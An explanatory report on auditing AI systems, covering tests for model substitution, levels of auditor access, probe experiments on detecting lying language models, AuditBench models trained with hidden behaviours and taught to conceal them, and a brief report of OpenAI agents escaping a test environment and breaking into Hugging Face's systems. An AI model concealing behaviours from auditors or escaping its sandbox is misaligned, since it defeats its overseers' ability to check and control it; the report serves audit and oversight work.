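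| IRIS (Zhang and colleagues) | Trusted source, samples of likely substitutes | 80 requests in the main commercial test | 85% on average with 30% of requests substituted | 1.7% |
| API-TAIL (Mei and colleagues) | Model weights, a set of legitimate settings | 200 requests | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings with 10% of requests substituted | At most 6.9% on any of 26 honest services |

The detection figures can't be used to rank the tests, because each was measured on a different task. Replacing every answer with another model's is much easier to detect than replacing one in ten, and KBF's perfect score is for complete replacement. To detect partial replacement 95% of the time, KBF needed two rounds of questions, and the substitute had to supply 15–34% of the answers if it was a budget model, or 22–55% if it was of a similar class. The IRIS figure excludes the 54 model pairs, out of 272, that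 the test could not separate well, many of them closely related. A test with no false alarms in 44 trials could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 7%.

Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. The most expensive KBF audit, of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, cost about $0.67, excluding the cost of creating the questions. Fang and colleagues tested 28 interfaces on six platforms that resell access to other companies' models. They flagged seven, six of which claimed to offer Anthropic's Claude.

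### How many requests to send

If a vendor substitutes only some requests, a short test may miss them all. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the number of requests an auditor needs:

m = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

Here δ is the chance she will accept of missing the substitution, ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, and q is the chance that a reply from the substitute reveals the substitution. They call such a reply a *tell*.

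Each request has probability εq of producing a tell, so the probability of seeing none in m requests is (1 − εq)^m, which is at most e^(−εqm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a miss, wants to detect substitution of 10% of requests, and expects 30% of the substitute's replies to be tells. She needs m = ln(20) / (0.1 × 0.3) = 3.00 / 0.03, or about 100 requests. Detecting a 5% share takes about 200 requests, and a 1% share about 1,000.

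This calculation assumes that the auditor raises the alarm after a single tell, which is safe only if the genuine model almost never produces one. If 1% of its replies looked like tells, an honest vendor would trigger the alarm in 63% of audits of 100 requests. To keep false alarms below 5%, the genuine model's rate has to be at most 0.05 / 100, or one reply in 2,000. To show that with 95% confidence, the auditor would need about 6,000 replies from the reference with no tells.

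When the two models are harder to tell apart, the auditor has to count tells and compare the count with what the genuine model would produce. The number of requests she needs then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving ε, the share she wants to detect, quadruples that number. She also has to estimate q from the substitutes she can think of, and the vendor may have used a different one.

### The honest vendor with different settings

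A vendor can run exactly the promised model and still fail a test of equality. It may use a different *temperature* (the setting that controls how much randomness goes into each word), discourage the model from repeating itself, or put standing instructions before every question. Zhu and colleagues found that one provider's service dropped the space at the start of each response, which shifted every position in the comparison. The 2024 test flagged the service in every trial before they restored the space and in 21% of trials afterward.

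Mei and colleagues deal with this by comparing the interface with a set of legitimate configurations. They run the claimed model under 16 to 19 combinations of settings and adjust for temperature. For each combination, they note how many very surprising responses an honest vendor could produce by chance, and they set the alarm threshold at the highest of these numbers.

The set has to include vendors' actual practices. When it omitted settings that discourage repetition, the test flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of audits of short responses. A service that added its own standing instructions failed 79% or 99% of the time, depending on response length, even though the set contained an example of such instructions.

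A more tolerant threshold also makes the tests miss more substitutes. With the threshold set this way, the 2024 test and the rank-based test detected none of the main substitutes when 10% of requests were substituted. Even with 400 requests in the audit and 25% of them substituted, API-TAIL had almost no power to detect the previous release of one model when the developer's platform served it with long responses.

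KBF avoids much of the problem because settings affect how a model words a sentence more than which facts it recalls. Fang and colleagues compared several tests under six combinations of role instructions, temperature and added documents. KBF raised no false alarms in 30 trials without a substitution and caught all 60 substitutions. IRIS raised six false alarms and caught 48 substitutions, while the 2024 test caught all 60 but raised 29 false alarms. It would be good for someone other than KBF's inventors to repeat this comparison.

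Statistical tests can detect differences between deployments, but they can't determine which differences a vendor is allowed to have. When Zhang and colleagues compared providers of the same open model, they could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs, and attributed this to real differences in compression and computation. If the insurer's contract promises an uncompressed model, compression is a breach even if no customer notices. If the contract doesn't mention compression, the auditor should rerun the tests that check whether the assistant meets its criteria. In either case, a detected difference is a reason to question the vendor but doesn't prove fraud.

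A dishonest vendor that recognises the test questions could pass by sending those to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Requests for random digits are easier to recognise than ordinary questions, and auditors can also generate fresh questions for KBF. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try their test against a vendor who knew exactly how it worked.

The insurer's auditor has a more basic problem because she talks to the assistant, not directly to the model. If she asks it for 80 random numbers, it will probably reply that it can only help with claims. She could ask the vendor for a test account that reaches the model directly. Failing that, she can compare the assistant's answers with its own earlier ones, as Gao and colleagues suggest for checking whether an interface has changed over time. She saves ten answers to each of 25 claims questions on the day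 of the audit and asks the same questions, ten times each, at a later date. If the answers differed, she would know that something had changed, though it might be the model, the vendor's instructions or a policy document that the insurer itself replaced.

### What the contract can add

These tests detect a change only after it has happened. A *version-pinning* clause obliges the vendor to keep using a particular version for a stated period, and a *change-notice* clause obliges it to warn the insurer before anything changes. With pinning, the auditor can say which version her results apply to and until when. With 30 days' notice, the insurer can rerun its tests before customers use the new version. The clauses also make an unannounced change of model a breach of contract, so a difference flagged by the tests can be evidence of a breach.

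A vendor could compress the model, or rewrite the instructions that tell it to pass on complaints, without changing the model's name. The clause should therefore list the model version, its compression, the settings, the instructions and the software that searches the documents. It should also require the vendor to record the version with every conversation. Urgent security fixes need an exception, with notice afterwards.

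The vendor can't promise the insurer more than its own supplier allows. A promise of 30 days' notice, for example, is unreliable if the vendor itself may learn of a change only on the day. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology start-up, lost access to Claude without warning. This disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the company's only recourse was a Google Form. The insurer's auditor should therefore ask to see the terms between the vendor and the model company, including how much notice the vendor gets when a version is retired.

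Even a pinned system needs monitoring, because the customers and their questions will change. The vendor may also fail to honor a contract clause, so the auditor should still repeat her 25 questions from time to time, especially in months when the vendor reports no changes.

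## How much access an auditor needs

So far the insurer's auditor has worked mostly from the outside, sending the assistant messages, reading its replies and looking through the insurer's own records. The vendor could give her access to much more, including the probabilities the model assigns to each word and the engineers who wrote the assistant's instructions. Vendors usually resist such requests, so she needs to know which ones are worth insisting on.

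### The levels of access

| Level | What the auditor gets | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs she chooses, and nothing else | Does the assistant hand over this complaint? |
| Grey-box | Outputs plus some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next token or the score behind a yes/no answer | How close did it come to missing the complaint? |
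| White-box | The whole model: its weights, its *activations* (the numbers it computes on the way to an output), its *gradients* (how the output would shift if those numbers changed slightly), and the ability to train it further, called *fine-tuning* | Does the model register a customer's nationality while it decides? |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data, internal test results and staff | Did the vendor ever test complaints in Polish? |

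Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) set out these levels in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Outside-the-box access is separate from the others, since an auditor can read every document the vendor has and still be unable to query the model. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count some of it as grey-box. Because researchers define the levels differently, it is safer for an audit report to list what the auditor was able to do than to give only the name of a level.

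Vadlamani and colleagues place trusted outside firms and regulators between internal teams, which see everything, and outside researchers, who see only outputs. Trusted outside firms typically get grey-box access, and regulators get grey-box or white-box access. The insurer didn't build its assistant, so its auditor has only black-box access, plus outside-the-box access to her own company's half of the arrangement. The employer's auditor has slightly more access because the ranking tool shows its scores.

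Auditors also need enough time, because in a week or so they can usually run only the tests they already have. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

### The case against black-box audits

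Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who sees only outputs cannot audit rigorously. Their argument has these premises:

1. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. Ordinary test sets miss *jailbreaks* (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and *backdoors* (hidden triggers that change its behaviour).
2. She can't test components separately. If a filter blocks a harmful answer, she doesn't learn what the model would have done without the filter.
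3. Her results depend on the questions she picked. A developer who knows the questions can correct those answers and leave the flaw in place.
4. Explanations based on outputs are unreliable. Methods that vary the input and watch the output can pick the wrong cause, and a language model's account of its own reasons often doesn't match how it reached the answer.
5. Outputs show that something went wrong but seldom why. The developer may then train the model on the failed examples without fixing the cause.
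6. White-box access reduces these problems. An auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, and fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that safety training only suppressed.
7. Outside-the-box access helps in other ways. Training data can reveal where a bias came from, and the developer's own test results show an auditor what nobody has tested yet.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" concludes that white-box and outside-the-box access allow much more scrutiny than black-box access alone. It also concludes that readers can't properly interpret an audit unless they know what access the auditor had.

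The best illustration from Casper and colleagues is a model that might flatter its users' politics. With black-box access, an auditor can only compare the model's replies to users who say they are conservative with its replies to users who say they are liberal. With white-box access, she can train a classifier to predict a user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to users' politics. This would be evidence that the behaviour is absent, which is hard to get from example replies. Casper and colleagues admit that such methods are imperfect.

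The argument is strongest for failures that are rare, hidden or provoked by an attacker. A finite number of queries can't prove that a system never does something, but many audit criteria don't require such proof. The insurer requires the assistant to hand over at least 95% of complaints, and the auditor can establish that with a stated confidence from a random sample of real conversations, however the model works inside. To establish that the assistant will never show a customer someone else's medical documents, which sampling can't do, she would want to read the software that controls which documents the model can fetch. This is outside-the-box access, and she would probably learn much less from the model's weights.

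### Why vendors refuse, and what outputs can show

Vendors' first objection is usually trade secrets. Cen and Alur consider how a developer trained a model to be arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product. Laws often protect such secrets even when they require an audit or risk assessment. California's privacy act, for example, exempts trade secrets from what a business must disclose under its risk assessment rules. Privacy is a separate problem, because training data and stored conversations can contain personal information. The EU's data protection law requires checks on data processing to be necessary and proportionate.

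Vendors also worry about security. Charnock and colleagues explain that an outsider may be able to work out a model's size and architecture from token probabilities alone, and that activations and gradients could reveal more, possibly even its weights. An auditor who works for several developers might also carry what she learns from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from their competitors.

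Cen and Alur argue instead that deeper access often provides poor evidence. Developers can get many different models from the same training data, so an auditor who has studied the data still doesn't know how the finished model behaves. The system's outputs are direct evidence of its behavior. With black-box access, an auditor can also test the system in situations that haven't arisen yet, and reuse the same tests after the vendor replaces the model. Cen and Alur therefore treat black-box access as the minimum for every audit and say auditors should add more where the question requires it.

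An auditor can learn little about a developer's intentions or practices from a system's outputs alone. Around 2017, Facebook's formula for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the formula might have questioned that weight years earlier.

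### What more access adds

Experiments can partly answer whether more access improves an audit. The most direct evidence comes from *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026). (Cen also co-wrote the case for black-box access as a minimum.) The paper compares access with two other things an auditor might ask for: data (more queries) and compute (a larger program to analyse the responses).

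The researchers chose audit questions whose true answers they knew, and trained a small neural network, the *probe*, to answer each question from what an auditor would see. They repeated this for every combination of access level, number of queries and probe size, then drew curves through the combinations that performed equally well. If one curve passes through both little access with many queries and much access with few queries, an auditor can make up for less access with more queries.

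| Task | Systems audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4–100 per estimate | 500–200,000 |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1–1,400 per classifier | 500–100,000 |
| Detect lies | Four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100–3,000 per model | About 1,200–30,000 |

In each task, Goyal and colleagues first gave the probe only the output. They then added the score or token probabilities, and then the model's *hidden layers* (its successive stages of calculation), starting with the one nearest the output.

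**Fairness gaps.** The probe had to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If the true gap is 0.20 and the probe estimates 0.26, its error is 0.06. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so it can be estimated from outputs alone. The employer's auditor should therefore ask to run more applications through the ranking tool before she asks for its weights. Goyal and colleagues tried at most 100 queries here, which is few for a tool that can score thousands of applications.

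**Manipulated answers.** Here a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Similarly, the ranking vendor might respond to a query about a rejected applicant with the result for a similar applicant the tool had accepted. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by *AUROC*, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

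With only the yes/no output, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however many queries or parameters the probe had. Averaged over those settings, the classifier's raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers discard. Together these raise the AUROC to only about 0.69, so an auditor with full access and average resources would miss many manipulated answers. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier.

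**Lies.** The language models' replies came from a public collection. Researchers had asked the models whether statements were true or false and instructed them either to be truthful or to deceive. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not that instruction. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Extra data did not fully make up for the missing layer. The probe reached 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. From text alone, it scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so a rule about access based on one model might not suit another.

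Goyal and colleagues then tried the probes on kinds of lie that were not in their training data, such as a model denying that it knows something when a user states a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For Llama and Mistral, the probes did no better than chance on one kind of lie, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one. More access or more training data sometimes made the results worse, plausibly because the probes learned peculiarities of the lies in their training set. An auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of deception to expect, so 0.67 is the more realistic guide. The insurer's auditor can often avoid the problem. If the assistant says a claim is approved, she can check the claims database without needing to know whether a false statement was a lie or a mistake.

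The experiment supports the general point that the value of access depends on the audit question, but an auditor shouldn't use its figures in a contract. The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks were tiny, took five inputs each and learned from synthetic data. The probes give only a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve, since a better method might learn more from the same access. For example, an auditor who knew the model's true answers to some queries could catch false ones from outputs alone. The contour plots show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which makes them somewhat optimistic.

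Other recent experiments also show that outputs can be enough for auditing small predictive models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), Liu and Yang trained models on data from a stroke trial and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, such as predicting too low a risk for a subgroup. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script written for the purpose found all 24. Giving GPT-6 Astra the weights of two models without planted flaws barely improved its description of what they computed. Liu and Yang had found the same in an earlier study of simulated patients, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), for networks of up to 38,401 weights, as long as the language model could run calculations.

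These models have few inputs, so an auditor can explore them thoroughly, much as the employer's auditor could explore a ranking tool that uses a few dozen facts about each applicant. The flaws were also large, and the prompt named the three kinds to look for. GPT-6 Astra reported many other problems, and 60% of those that could be checked automatically failed the check. Most of the ones that failed were real features of the model but were too small to pass. An auditor who uses a language model this way needs to verify every problem it reports, which she can do with more queries.

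For language models, the evidence is mixed. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, and taught them not to confess. An AI agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best black-box tools, which had another model write many varied prompts, raised this to between 52% and 58%. White-box tools did worse than the best black-box tools, though some helped on the models that were easiest to audit. One that pushed the model's activations towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%. This was partly because the agent often failed to use the evidence its tools produced, so the tools might rank differently with a better investigator.

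Goyal and colleagues mention an earlier contest that had the opposite result. A team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Since the successful team also had the training data, it isn't clear how much the weights contributed.

"Black-box" also covers quite different kinds of access. The best tools in AuditBench could write the first words of the model's reply or send it raw text outside the chat format, and a customer's chat window allows neither. The insurer's auditor might learn more by asking for a flexible test interface than by asking for weights she has no means to analyse.

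### When the auditee chooses the evidence

Cen and Alur's claim that black-box results are certain to reflect how an AI system would behave in practice holds only if the auditor tests the same system that customers use. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, point out that many audits use a special interface controlled by the company under audit. The company could connect that interface to a fair model and keep a discriminatory one in production. They call this *fairwashing*, and show that an auditor with only one source of evidence can't detect it.

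A selection of records can mislead an auditor even when every record is genuine. Suppose the ranking tool shortlists 30% of men all year, but 30% of women from January to June and only 18% from July to December. If equal numbers of women apply in each half, their rate for the year is 24%. If the employer hands over only the first six months' records, the auditor will find equal rates for men and women. New York City's rules for bias audits of hiring tools come close to allowing this. As Cen and Alur describe them, auditors must use historical data if there is enough of it, and employers may exclude periods as long as they disclose the choice. An employer might leave out the later months without intending to deceive anyone, for example because a new records system made them awkward to retrieve.

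To keep the auditee from selecting the cases, the auditor draws the sample herself. She asks for a list of every application in the year, checks its length against another record, such as the number of confirmation emails, and picks cases from the list.

To check whether the vendor has given her a special test system, the insurer's auditor can send *unannounced queries* through the ordinary customer channel. Researchers who study online platforms do this with automated accounts, called sock puppets, that behave like users. The auditor should get permission from her own management, but the vendor doesn't need to know the date. Suppose she takes 200 past complaints, removes the personal details, and sends each one both to the vendor's test account and through the live chat. The test account hands over 196 and the live chat 180. If both were the same system, chance would produce a difference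 that large only about one time in a thousand. The tests for a substituted model described earlier might miss this difference, because the vendor may be using the same model in both places but with better instructions in the test account.

She can also cross-check the test system against records of real traffic that the vendor does not control. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that these records can be imperfect, as long as the auditor knows roughly how they should correspond to the test system's outputs. For instance, the employer may have kept only the order in which applicants appeared, while the vendor's test account returns scores. The auditor can still resubmit the old applications and check whether the scores reproduce that order. A few swaps between neighbours might come from rounding, but an applicant who moves from 200th place to 10th needs an explanation.

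None of this helps if the vendor can edit the trusted record. The insurer should therefore receive its conversation logs as they are created and store them on its own systems. If the vendor sends logs only on request, it has time to choose which ones to hand over.

### Arrangements that give access safely

Much of the dispute over access is about leaks. Some methods let an auditor examine material without taking a copy, but they vary widely in how ready they are for use.

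*Contractual audit rights* need no new technology. The insurer can require a test account with the same configuration as the live system, permission to send unannounced queries, the vendor's own test results and interviews with its engineers. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds permissive rate limits, since an auditor allowed only 50 queries a day may never finish. The contract should also set a response time and let the insurer share findings with its regulator. It can address many of the vendor's concerns through confidentiality clauses and accounts that expire after the audit. A small insurer may lack the bargaining power to get these rights and have to accept a large vendor's standard terms, though a bank in the United States could at least point to its regulators' guidance on vendor models. If the vendor refuses access, the auditor's report has to say so.

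*Supervised access on site* suits material that the vendor won't send out, such as source code or weights. This is routine in other industries. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities. AI companies can now offer such access too, but the terms can remove much of the benefit. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand, according to Goyal and colleagues. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. An auditor should negotiate the questions, the systems she may test and the right to publish before the visit.

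A vendor can also keep the model on its own servers and let the auditor run analyses there remotely. Casper and colleagues call this *de facto white-box access*. In one version, the auditor develops tests on a mock model and the vendor then runs them on the real one. Some developers already let customers fine-tune models through an interface without seeing the weights. In 2024, Casper and colleagues still considered it an open research problem to build an interface that was both secure and flexible enough for audits.

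A *secure enclave* is a sealed part of a computer where the vendor's model can run on the auditor's test cases without either side seeing the other's material. Hiding the test cases would also stop the vendor from preparing for them. Charnock and colleagues write that enclaves must become more efficient and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. All parties also have to be online at the same time, which is inconvenient.

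*Cryptographic proofs* are the least mature option for large models. A vendor can use a *zero-knowledge proof* to show that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data or model it used. For example, it could publish a fingerprint of its ranking model and later prove that the model with that fingerprint produced a given set of scores. Charnock and colleagues judge that neither these proofs nor enclaves are practical enough yet for reliable use at scale.

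*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to reduce auditors' work. The parties publicly choose a sample of cases, the model's owner runs all of them and announces the statistics, and each auditor verifies the claim by running a small fraction herself. If g is the smallest error she wants to catch, the sample grows with 1/g² but her share grows only with 1/g. For an error of one percentage point, ignoring constant factors, the owner runs 10,000 cases and she runs 100. These results are theoretical, and the people involved must still choose the cases well, because a proof that the vendor computed its statistics correctly is of little use if the sample contains, for example, hardly any complaints in Polish.

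## Evidence from documents, interviews and controls

A vendor that won't open its model may still let the auditor read its test reports and interview its engineers. The insurer's own staff can show her their procedures, training records and minutes of meetings, such as the one that approved the assistant. All of this is *process evidence*, which concerns how people built, approved and tested a system and how they run it now. *Behavioural evidence* concerns what the system does with particular inputs, and 400 stored conversations would be mostly of this kind.

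Process evidence is only an indirect guide to how a system behaves. An assistant that nobody tested may work well, and a team that followed every procedure may still have launched one that misses complaints in Polish. But process evidence is the most direct evidence of whether anyone at the insurer would notice a fault and have the authority to fix it.

### Testing a control

Financial auditors have a well-developed method for checking *controls*, the measures an organisation relies on to limit a risk. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, distinguishes two properties of a control. A control has *design effectiveness* if it would prevent or catch the errors it is meant for, provided that people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as prescribed. It has *operating effectiveness* if it works as designed in practice and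 the people who perform it have that authority and competence.

The insurer's rule is that complaints go to a person, who replies within two working days. To test the rule's design, the auditor does a *walkthrough*. She follows one complaint through to the reply, as she did to draw the system boundary, but this time she uses the same screens and documents as the staff and asks at each step what they are supposed to do and what happens if they can't. Suppose she finds that one employee looks after the mailbox, with no deputy, and that this employee may apologise to customers but can't reopen a refused claim. Complaints would then wait while the employee was on holiday, and a customer with a wrongly refused claim would get an apology instead of the money. Both are design faults, because they would happen even if everyone followed the procedure perfectly.

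She tests whether the control works in practice by comparing handover and reply times for 60 handovers from across the year. Staff answered 51 within two working days. Seven of the nine late replies fell in the six weeks when the employee was away, so most of the delay came from having no deputy, and reminding staff of the deadline would not have helped.

AS 2201 lists four kinds of test in order of the evidence they usually produce, from least to most:

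| Test | What the insurer's auditor does | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks the team leader how quickly staff reply | The team leader may describe the procedure instead of the practice |
| Observation | Spends a morning with the team | People take more care when someone is watching |
| Inspection | Compares the recorded times for 60 handovers | The recorded "reply" may be an automatic acknowledgement |
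| Re-performance | Decides for herself which of the 60 complaints were urgent, then compares her decisions with the team's | The 60 may not include the difficult cases |

Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control works, and the auditor usually needs more evidence to conclude that it works than that it doesn't. But one unanswered complaint doesn't prove that a control has failed, because the standard accepts that an effective control can have some deviations.

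A weakness counts even if it has caused no harm yet. Under AS 2201, its severity depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the control will miss an error, and how large that error could be. The auditor can therefore report the lack of a deputy in March, before anyone goes on holiday.

The standard's treatment of automated controls does not transfer well to AI. The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to be less risky than one that depends on an individual, as long as the company manages its IT properly. That is reasonable for a program that blocks unsigned invoices, but the insurer's first control is a language model that recognises most complaints and misses some. Whether that control operates effectively depends on the model's behaviour, which documents cannot establish.

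### A framework for interviews and ratings

An auditor can learn about more than controls from the people around a system. Kim and colleagues built a four-part framework for examining a system's whole history, from the first idea to monitoring after launch.

The *responsibility matrix* is a grid whose rows are six groups of people: leaders, designers, developers, the staff who put the system into service, end users, and the communities the system affects. Its columns are the stages of the system's life. Each cell records how involved that group was at that stage, so the auditor knows whom to ask about what. Kim and colleagues leave the cells blank because the right division of work differs between systems.

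The *interview protocol* contains questions for each group and stage. For example, leaders explain what would make them shut the system down, and end users explain how they use its output to reach a decision. Asking several groups about the same thing can reveal conflicting answers. The employer's head of recruitment might say that people review every application, while the recruiters say they stop at the 50th name on the list.

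The *maturity matrix* turns the answers into ratings. It has 41 subcategories, such as data collection and end-user guidance. The auditor rates each one twice, once for the process the team followed, based mainly on interviews, and once for the outcome, based on *artifacts* such as data, code and test results. The four levels are lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. If the insurer has a procedure for switching the assistant back to an earlier version but nobody has tested it, the outcome rating for handling harm is basic. To reach intermediate, the insurer must have tested the procedure, given people defined roles and set up automated alerts.

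The *report template* sets out who gave interviews, which artifacts the auditor saw, her ratings and her recommendations. She takes the recommendations from the description of the next level up, so the insurer would learn that it has to rehearse the switch. Each stage and the system as a whole also receive one of four grades:

| Grade | Meaning | When a stage receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Too little access to judge | The auditor could not rate at least one subcategory |
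| 2 | Below baseline expectations | At least one rating is lagging |
| 3 | Meets the baseline, but not best practice | The lowest rating is basic |
| 4 | Meets best practice | Every rating is intermediate or better |

The system's overall grade is the lowest grade of any stage. This prevents an organisation from hiding a serious gap behind a good average, but it also means that a system with one lagging rating out of 82 gets the same overall grade as a system with 82 lagging ratings. The rule also disadvantages organisations that buy AI. If the insurer's vendor won't explain how it collected its data, the assistant gets a 1 however well the insurer runs it. The grades for each stage are therefore more useful to readers of such a report.

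### Two trials and six experts

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems, with interviews of one to two hours. The first was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had already abandoned it. They interviewed four employees there. The second, still in testing, was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed seven people involved in it.

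The interviews about the tagging tool showed that leaders had wanted to show that the business was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the project was technically feasible. The team had not properly consulted the employees who were supposed to use the tool, and one designer described it as "building something that no one was asking for". Those employees disliked it in testing, and the firm never deployed it. At the housing agency, an end user wanted to know what effect the tool had on people but had no way of finding out. Three successive teams had worked on that tool, and some knowledge of early decisions was lost when the people who made them left.

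The six experts worked in assurance, auditing or governance, mostly at financial and car companies. They gave their opinions after a presentation of about ten minutes. Most thought the framework was comprehensive and expected experienced auditors to learn it easily. One found it too high-level, and another thought it suited general-purpose AI less well. Three experts suggested changes for companies that use other companies' models, such as adding a role for the people who integrate those models, which would help with the insurer's assistant and the employer's ranking tool. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to a third-party review.

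These trials show that the questions can reveal real problems in two quite different organisations, but they are weak evidence for much beyond that. The researchers developed the maturity matrix partly from their interviews about the tagging tool and then applied it to the same tool, which they knew had failed. They did not collect data, performance results or documentation for either system, so they never properly tried the outcome half of the matrix. Nobody from the communities affected by the housing tool took part. The researchers also did not compare the matrix with an ordinary audit, which might have found the same problems, or test whether two auditors working separately would give the same ratings. Three of the experts thought mistakes could arise, partly because auditors' judgements differ. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say a full test would follow organisations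 for years.

An auditor can still use the questions now. I would be more careful with the grades, which look more precise than the evidence behind them. <br>

### Guidance from the audit profession

Two sets of guidance help auditors decide what to ask. The older one is a white paper on auditing machine learning in government, written by the national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. It includes a catalogue of suggested audits based on risk and a helper tool that produces a questionnaire for a particular audit, according to the German office (Bundesrechnungshof, *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*).

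In *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, Beckstrom suggests asking, for example, whether the agency had a clear goal for the system, whether anyone can maintain it after they leave if consultants built it, and whether the developers tested the model on its training data. If they did, its measured accuracy is probably too high, because the model was fitted to those same data. Good documentation also lets an auditor with enough technical knowledge reproduce the model and check whether the results match.

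The offices don't expect every auditor to be a specialist, but they differ in how much they emphasise technical knowledge. Beckstrom, who works for the Norwegian office, thinks highly specialised knowledge isn't always necessary if the agency has ample documentation and staff who understand the model. The United Kingdom's National Audit Office (NAO) says auditors need to understand common programming languages and the basics of cloud services. Both can be right, because finding a fault in the code takes much more technical skill than finding that nobody set a goal.

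The NAO also notes that the developers of a model are rarely the people who use it in decisions, and that those users may never tell the developers what they need. The developers then improve a numerical score and neglect fairness or legal requirements. Interviews are well suited to finding this problem because an auditor can ask both groups separately what the system is for.

The other guidance is for internal auditors. The IIA (2024) updated its *Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework* in September 2024 to cover generative AI in more depth. It has four parts: an overview of AI, first steps, the framework itself (governance, management and internal audit), and a practitioner's guide with a checklist. For the first steps, the IIA recommends that auditors read the organisation's policies, strategy and recent board reports, then ask how it uses AI. They should ask the data science team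 what each system does, what data it uses and what its limits are, take an initial look at the design of the controls, and ask executives who is responsible for AI risk.

In 2026 the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) added support tools for its AI framework, which IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) described in August as recent. According to the IIA's *AI Framework Support Tools*, they include four questionnaires. One helps the audit committee judge whether internal audit covers AI adequately. The others help auditors and risk managers examine how the board oversees AI and how management handles its risks.

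Questionnaires are a sensible way to start, but their answers count as inquiry, the weakest of the four kinds of evidence. If the insurer's managers tick a box saying they monitor the assistant, the auditor should ask for last month's monitoring report and find out what anyone did in response.

### What national auditors found

The Netherlands Court of Audit has gone further than most in applying such guidance to real systems. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, by Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues, describes the framework the Court published in January 2021. It covers governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, ethics, and general IT controls such as access rights and backups. The Court tried the framework on three government algorithms, which ranged from simple decision trees to facial recognition.

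In its 2021 work, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that one minister had no information about the quality of an algorithm and referred the auditors to the supplier. The court recommended that agencies put the arrangements for algorithms they buy, including liability, into a contract.

A larger audit followed in May 2022. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) gives these results:

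| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Decides whether people are medically fit to drive | Met all basic requirements |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Met all basic requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks whether benefit payments are in order | Met all basic requirements |
| Police | Predicts where and when incidents are likely | No check for bias |
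| Identity data office | Assesses passport photographs | Could not verify the algorithm's assessments; no assessment of data protection |
| Migration directorate | Checks whether foreigners are already registered | No agreement with its contractor on who was responsible for what |
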